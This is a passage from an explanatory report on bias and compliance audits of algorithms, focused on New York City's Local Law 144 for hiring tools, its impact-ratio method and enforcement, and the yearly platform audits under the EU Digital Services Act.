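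In a follow-up to Gender Shades, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini tested more directly whether naming a company matters. They retested the three companies named in the original audit and added two that it hadn't named, Amazon and Kairos. The three named companies had reduced their errors, especially for darker-skinned women, and Amazon and Kairos performed worse than they did. This suggests that public criticism prompted the improvements, but the companies weren't chosen at random for naming, and the named ones might have improved anyway. They also knew what kind of test to expect.

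Johnson and colleagues report that many organisations cited Gender Shades when they suspended the sale or use of facial recognition. Their study examines 40 campaigns against algorithms, mostly in the United States, in areas such as policing, hiring and welfare. The algorithms' owners had abandoned 24 of them in at least one place.

The researchers reconstructed a timeline for each case. Typically, people discovered the algorithm or a harm, gathered evidence, publicised it and confronted the owner, who then decided whether to repair or abandon the system. Audits were usually part of gathering evidence, so their effect depended on what other people did next. For example, after an Associated Press story about algorithms that screen reports of child abuse, a US senator contacted the Oregon department that used such a tool with questions about racial bias. Oregon decided to stop using the tool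 two weeks after the story appeared.

Owners voluntarily abandoned most of the 24 algorithms. Cases that went through the courts or regulators took much longer, often several years, and cost more. The lawyers for disabled people in Idaho spent more than $40,000 on experts and 2,000 hours of their own time. After abandoning an algorithm, most owners left its past decisions in place, which makes the Dutch government's compensation plan unusual.

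Johnson and colleagues searched for cases in which critics had demanded abandonment or an owner had already agreed to it, and they favoured cases with enough public information to build a timeline. The 24 abandoned algorithms therefore don't represent a success rate of 60%. The researchers also relied on public explanations, although owners may have had financial reasons that they didn't disclose.

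Successful audits are much more likely to get press coverage. If 20 of 500 audits changed something, and the press covered all 20 but only 20 of the 480 failures, a collection based on press coverage would show a success rate of 50% instead of 4%. The hardest failures to count are audits that newsrooms dropped after finding nothing.

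## Audits required by law

Most of the newsrooms, campaigners and agencies that ran audits did so voluntarily, but the law in New York City and the European Union requires some companies to pay for an audit every year. These laws are a test of whether auditing methods get used when audits are compulsory.

### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers software that scores, ranks or classifies people who apply for a job or promotion. An employer or employment agency may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The city began to enforce the law in July 2023. The employer is responsible for meeting this requirement, although most employers lease the software from a vendor.

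The auditor first works out the selection rate for each group, meaning the share of applicants whom the tool moved forward. The main result is the impact ratio:

Impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose a tool selects 30 of 100 applicants in one group and 40 of 100 in another. The first group's impact ratio is 0.30/0.40, or 0.75. If the tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median for all applicants. The auditor calculates ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations such as Asian women.

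The employer must post a summary on its website that gives the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, the rates and the ratios. It must also tell candidates who live in the city that it will use the tool, at least ten business days before doing so.

New York City's Local Law 144 sets no passing score for the bias audits it requires. American federal agencies compare groups' selection rates and use a ratio of 0.8 as a rule of thumb for deciding which hiring practices to examine more closely, so a ratio of 0.75 falls below their threshold. But *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), guidance from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, confirms that employers don't have to act on a poor result under Local Law 144, though other laws still ban discrimination.

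The ratio can also mislead because it doesn't account for sample size. In the invented example, the 95% interval for the gap between the groups runs from about −3 to 23 percentage points, so chance could explain the gap. With 1,000 applicants in each group and the same selection rates, the interval would be about 6 to 14 points, but the ratio would still be 0.75. The rules don't require a margin of error. In one of the city's worked examples, a tool selected 7 of 17 Native American women, which gave a ratio of 0.79. One more selection would have raised it to 0.90.

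For tools that give scores, an impact ratio based on the median may miss disparities in who is selected. If two groups of 100 applicants each have 50 people above the median, the impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, 15 from one group and five from the other, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.33.

Unlike a paired test, an impact ratio compares real applicants, who may have different qualifications. A low ratio is therefore a reason to investigate, but it does not prove that the tool treats equally qualified candidates differently.

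### Why a missing audit proves little

For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 Cornell University students search for audits as a job applicant might. In late 2023, the students checked the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers confirmed audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

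Those numbers don't show how many employers broke the law, because the law covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. The city's rules define this as relying on the tool's output alone, giving it more weight than any other factor, or using it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives a software score 40% of the weight, and an interview and past experience 30% each, therefore needs an audit, while one that gives the score and the interview 35% each and past experience 30% doesn't, provided that the score never overrules the other factors. Both employers could be using the same software, and applicants can't see the weights.

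Wright and colleagues list seven possible reasons for a missing audit or notice:

- The employer uses no such tool.
- It has decided that the law doesn't cover its tool.
- It doesn't know about the law.
- It is still looking for an auditor.
- It has an audit but has decided not to post it.
- It sends notices to candidates by post or email.
- It has posted the documents where few people would find them.

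The first is lawful, and so is the second if the employer is right. An employer that uses a covered tool without posting an audit is in breach, whether it is unaware of the law, waiting for an auditor or withholding the results. Employers may send notices privately, but they must still post the audit. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law, so it is possible to count the employers that comply but not those that don't. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance".

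Of the 26 employers who replied to the researchers, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One company used automated tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs to comply with the law, an effect that would not show up in a count of published audits.

An employer also has a reason not to publish a bad result. Wright and colleagues put the largest possible fine at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. A discrimination case could cost far more, and a published ratio below 0.8 could become evidence in one. Of 386 ratios in the reports the researchers collected, only nine were below 0.8, and one employer had taken down a report that contained two low results.

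This pattern could arise even if many tools performed badly. Suppose 100 employers commission audits, and 50 of the audits contain a ratio below 0.8. If 40 of the employers with good results publish them but only five of those with bad results do, bad results will make up 11% of the published audits, compared with 50% of all audits.

### What the published audits contained

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find from the law's first 16 months. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, because some reports covered several tools or jobs. Eleven auditors produced the reports, and three firms together produced over half of them.

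Fifty-three percent of the audits included at least one ratio below 0.8. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the earlier study, because an audit with dozens of ratios counts towards the 53% even if only one is low. It does show that some employers published unfavourable results.

Missing data was a more serious problem. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had no recorded race or sex, and the auditor left them out of the ratios. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If a tool selected *s* of the *n* applicants known to belong to a group, and *x* applicants are unknown, the group's true selection rate could lie anywhere in this range:

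*s*/(*n* + *x*) ≤ selection rate ≤ (*s* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*)

Suppose a tool selected 45 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, so the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's was 0.9, and another 50 applicants didn't state their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's rate would be 45/150, or 30%, and the ratio would be 0.6. If all 50 were women and the tool selected them all, the ratio would be about 1.27.

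Across the audits that disclosed enough information, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case, which unrealistically puts every applicant whose group was unknown into a single group. The figure fell to 28% when the researchers assumed instead that these applicants were divided between groups in the same proportions as the known ones.

The law normally requires auditors to use records of real applicants, but allows "test data" if there are too few records. The city set no standards for such data. At least one audit used scores from a random number generator, and another used data that gave every group the same selection rate. Neither audit can show how the software treats people. Only 16% of the reports used test data, so these flaws don't discredit the rest.

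Employers may also pool their records with those of other companies that use the same tool. This gives the auditor a larger sample, but a reader often can't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the report. A tool might have a ratio of 0.9 across ten companies and 0.6 at one of them. Several companies that used HireVue's software posted reports with some identical results, which probably came from the same analysis.

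The students found the search for reports frustrating, and Wright and colleagues judged that none of the reports explained enough to help someone decide whether to apply.

### Auditors, vendors and payment

Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 people involved in the law's audits, including auditors, for *Auditing Work*. Most supported the law's aims but thought it worked poorly.

The auditors disagreed about what independence meant. The rules bar audits by anyone who helped to build or use the tool, works for the employer or vendor, or has a financial interest in either. An employer can still choose and pay its auditor, and auditors don't need the city's approval. Many interviewees already had a relationship with the companies they audited, and some sold them other services. One argued that working closely with a client produced better data and therefore a better audit. Two others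 noted that American law prohibits financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit.

Auditors also had trouble getting data. Employers hired the auditors, but vendors often held the records and had no duty under the law to supply them. Some clients had never recorded applicants' race or sex. The city doesn't allow auditors to guess these from other information, but interviewees reported that some did so from names. One client without data on gender had assumed that half its applicants were women.

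The rules also require a description of the data but don't prevent an employer or auditor from choosing favourable records. One auditor said of a client's dataset that "we could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". The auditor denied doing this, and the interviews don't show how often anyone does. But several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it, which supports the suspicion that published results are better than typical ones.

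Auditors said the law had led clients to document their systems and manage data better. These auditors also sold help with such work, so they had a reason to speak well of the law.

### Enforcement from 2023 to 2026

At first, the city relied on complaints to enforce the law. Its guidance asks people who complain to name the tool and explain the suspected violation, but an applicant who received no notice may not know that a tool was used. Gerchick and colleagues, writing in 2025, knew of no enforcement action.

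In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review that called the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found 17 possible breaches at the same companies, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). Because these were possible breaches, the figures are better evidence of weak checking by the city than of how many employers broke the law.

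According to the Comptroller's announcement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the city also had particular trouble when employers disclosed nothing. This made employers that posted no audit harder to catch than those that posted a flawed one.

Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city agreed to most of the recommendations. They work for DCI Consulting, one of the three firms that produced most of the published reports, so they would gain from stricter enforcement.

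By late 2026, the city had more capacity to act. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to its clients, describes an agency with a new commissioner, a larger budget, more staff and a new division for research and data analysis. Algorithmic decision-making was one of the agency's early priorities. In October, the commissioner set out an AI strategy that emphasised enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. The city has also ordered a study of how automated tools affect employees.

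More inspectors could find missing audits, but they would still have to establish whether each tool was covered. To do so, they would have to ask employers for records of how they weigh a score against other factors. Illinois has avoided part of this problem. According to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), amendments in force there since January 2026 prohibit the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and require employers to give notice of its use.

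### Yearly audits of the largest platforms

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to have an independent audit at least once a year, at their own expense. The auditor checks whether the company has met its duties under the act, including those to assess and reduce systemic risks. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) notes that the auditor must also check whether the company has kept its voluntary commitments, such as those in codes of conduct.

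The act's rules on auditor independence are stricter than New York's. An auditor can't have sold the platform other services on the same subjects in the previous year, can't audit it for more than ten years in a row, and can't accept a fee that depends on the result. But the platform still chooses the auditor. Large professional firms do much of this work. The accounting firm EY, for example, audited Google Search and Pinterest.

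*Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) reproduces the list of what each report must contain, including the auditor's methods, main findings, any outside parties consulted and an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Unless the opinion is positive, the platform must publish its response to the auditor's recommendations. It can reject a recommendation if it explains why.

An auditor can use documents, interviews and samples of past decisions to check many of the act's duties, such as whether a platform assessed its risks on time or has a working complaints procedure. Other duties require testing the system. For example, a policy against profiling minors doesn't show what adverts a 16-year-old receives, so researchers used automated accounts to audit TikTok's advertising.

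The European Commission's detailed rules allow auditors to run experiments, including on algorithms, but the published opinion alone doesn't show whether they did. One auditor could give a positive opinion after reading the platform's policies, and another could do so after comparing hundreds of test accounts. Readers have to check the description of methods to tell the difference. Platforms can also remove confidential information before publication, and Pinterest posted its 2024 report with redactions.

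Researchers have proposed ways to make the audits more empirical. *Beyond the Checkbox* argues that compliance should include tests of platforms' algorithms, and *Doing Audits Right?* (2025) examines how auditors could sample content and assess whether it is legal. These proposals suggest that the methods were not yet standard, but don't show how many auditors already used them.

### The reports published in 2026

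By 1 December 2026, many of that year's reports were out. They are long and legalistic, so the news site Tech Policy Press built a searchable library of them. Scott and Jahangir (2026) describe the library in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*. It contains the platforms' risk assessments, the auditors' reports and the platforms' responses. Users can connect an AI assistant, ask questions in ordinary language and get answers with links to the original pages.

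The library makes the audits easier to read, but it searches for exact words, so a search for "sock puppet" would miss an audit that used "test account". It can also misread tables, footnotes and scanned pages. A journalist whose search found no mention of controlled tests would therefore have to read the report before claiming that there were none.

Child safety was the main theme of the 2026 reports. Pornhub again refused to introduce age verification across its site, arguing that this would drive people to less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected this argument and rated the company non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running.

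Pornhub's first adverse rating is good evidence that an auditor will sometimes criticise the company that pays it. Criticism may not be enough, though, since Pornhub kept its position afterwards. The auditor didn't need a controlled test, because Pornhub openly stated what it wouldn't do. It is harder to know whether an auditor would find a fault that a platform hadn't disclosed.

In its risk assessment, TikTok reported labelling 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, about 70% of them automatically. Scott and Jahangir point out that it was unclear whether this covered all the AI-generated content on the platform. An auditor could confirm the count from TikTok's records, but the records would not show how many AI-generated videos TikTok missed. To estimate that, the auditor could test the labelling by uploading AI-generated videos and counting how many were labelled, or have people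 check a random sample of unlabelled videos.

Scott and Jahangir caution that the reports don't show whether platforms are keeping users safe. A company can meet its duty to assess a risk even if the risk remains high.

### Do mandates improve auditing?

The best argument for these laws is that few companies would otherwise publish anything comparable. Local Law 144 created paid work for auditors and a minimum set of figures that employers must report. It also led to new software, such as a tool that Galdon Clavell and González Sendino's company built to help employers comply, described in their paper *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025). The law requires every auditor to use the same calculation, which made it much easier for outsiders to combine the results of 116 audits.

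Critics argue that audits can easily end up covering only what the law requires. Nearly every report that Gerchick and colleagues examined covered only the legally required groups, leaving out age and disability. An employer that wants to comply cheaply has little reason to pay for more, and an auditor that finds extra problems may lose the client. One auditor gave tools a "pass" even where most applicants' demographic data were missing, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published report in which that auditor failed a tool. The auditor could have been lenient, but clients may also have withheld reports of failed audits.

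The evidence supports criticism of New York's law more strongly than criticism of mandates in general, because many of the law's weaknesses come from choices that another law could change. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central public archive, a standard format and a ban on overwriting old reports. Legislators could also require vendors to supply data, auditors to use the employer's actual cut-off score, and employers to explain or correct a low ratio.

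It is harder to remove the incentive for auditors to win work by being lenient with the companies that pay them. Wright and colleagues cite research on pollution control that found false data from outside auditors as well as from the companies they inspected. A regulator could reduce this incentive by assigning auditors itself and paying them from a fund to which all covered companies contribute.

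### Which methods the law brought into use

Legal requirements spread the use of the calculation specified in New York's rules. The city took this calculation from federal guidelines on employee selection rather than from research on algorithms. The rules don't require a paired test, a check for noise or an experiment on the software. An auditor with too few real records could run a paired test to create test data, but could also comply by using random numbers as the data.

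Paid specialists, including software engineers, social statisticians and occupational psychologists, ran these audits. Job applicants can read the results and complain to the city if they suspect a tool, but Local Law 144 gives them no right to test it themselves or to see the individual records behind a ratio.
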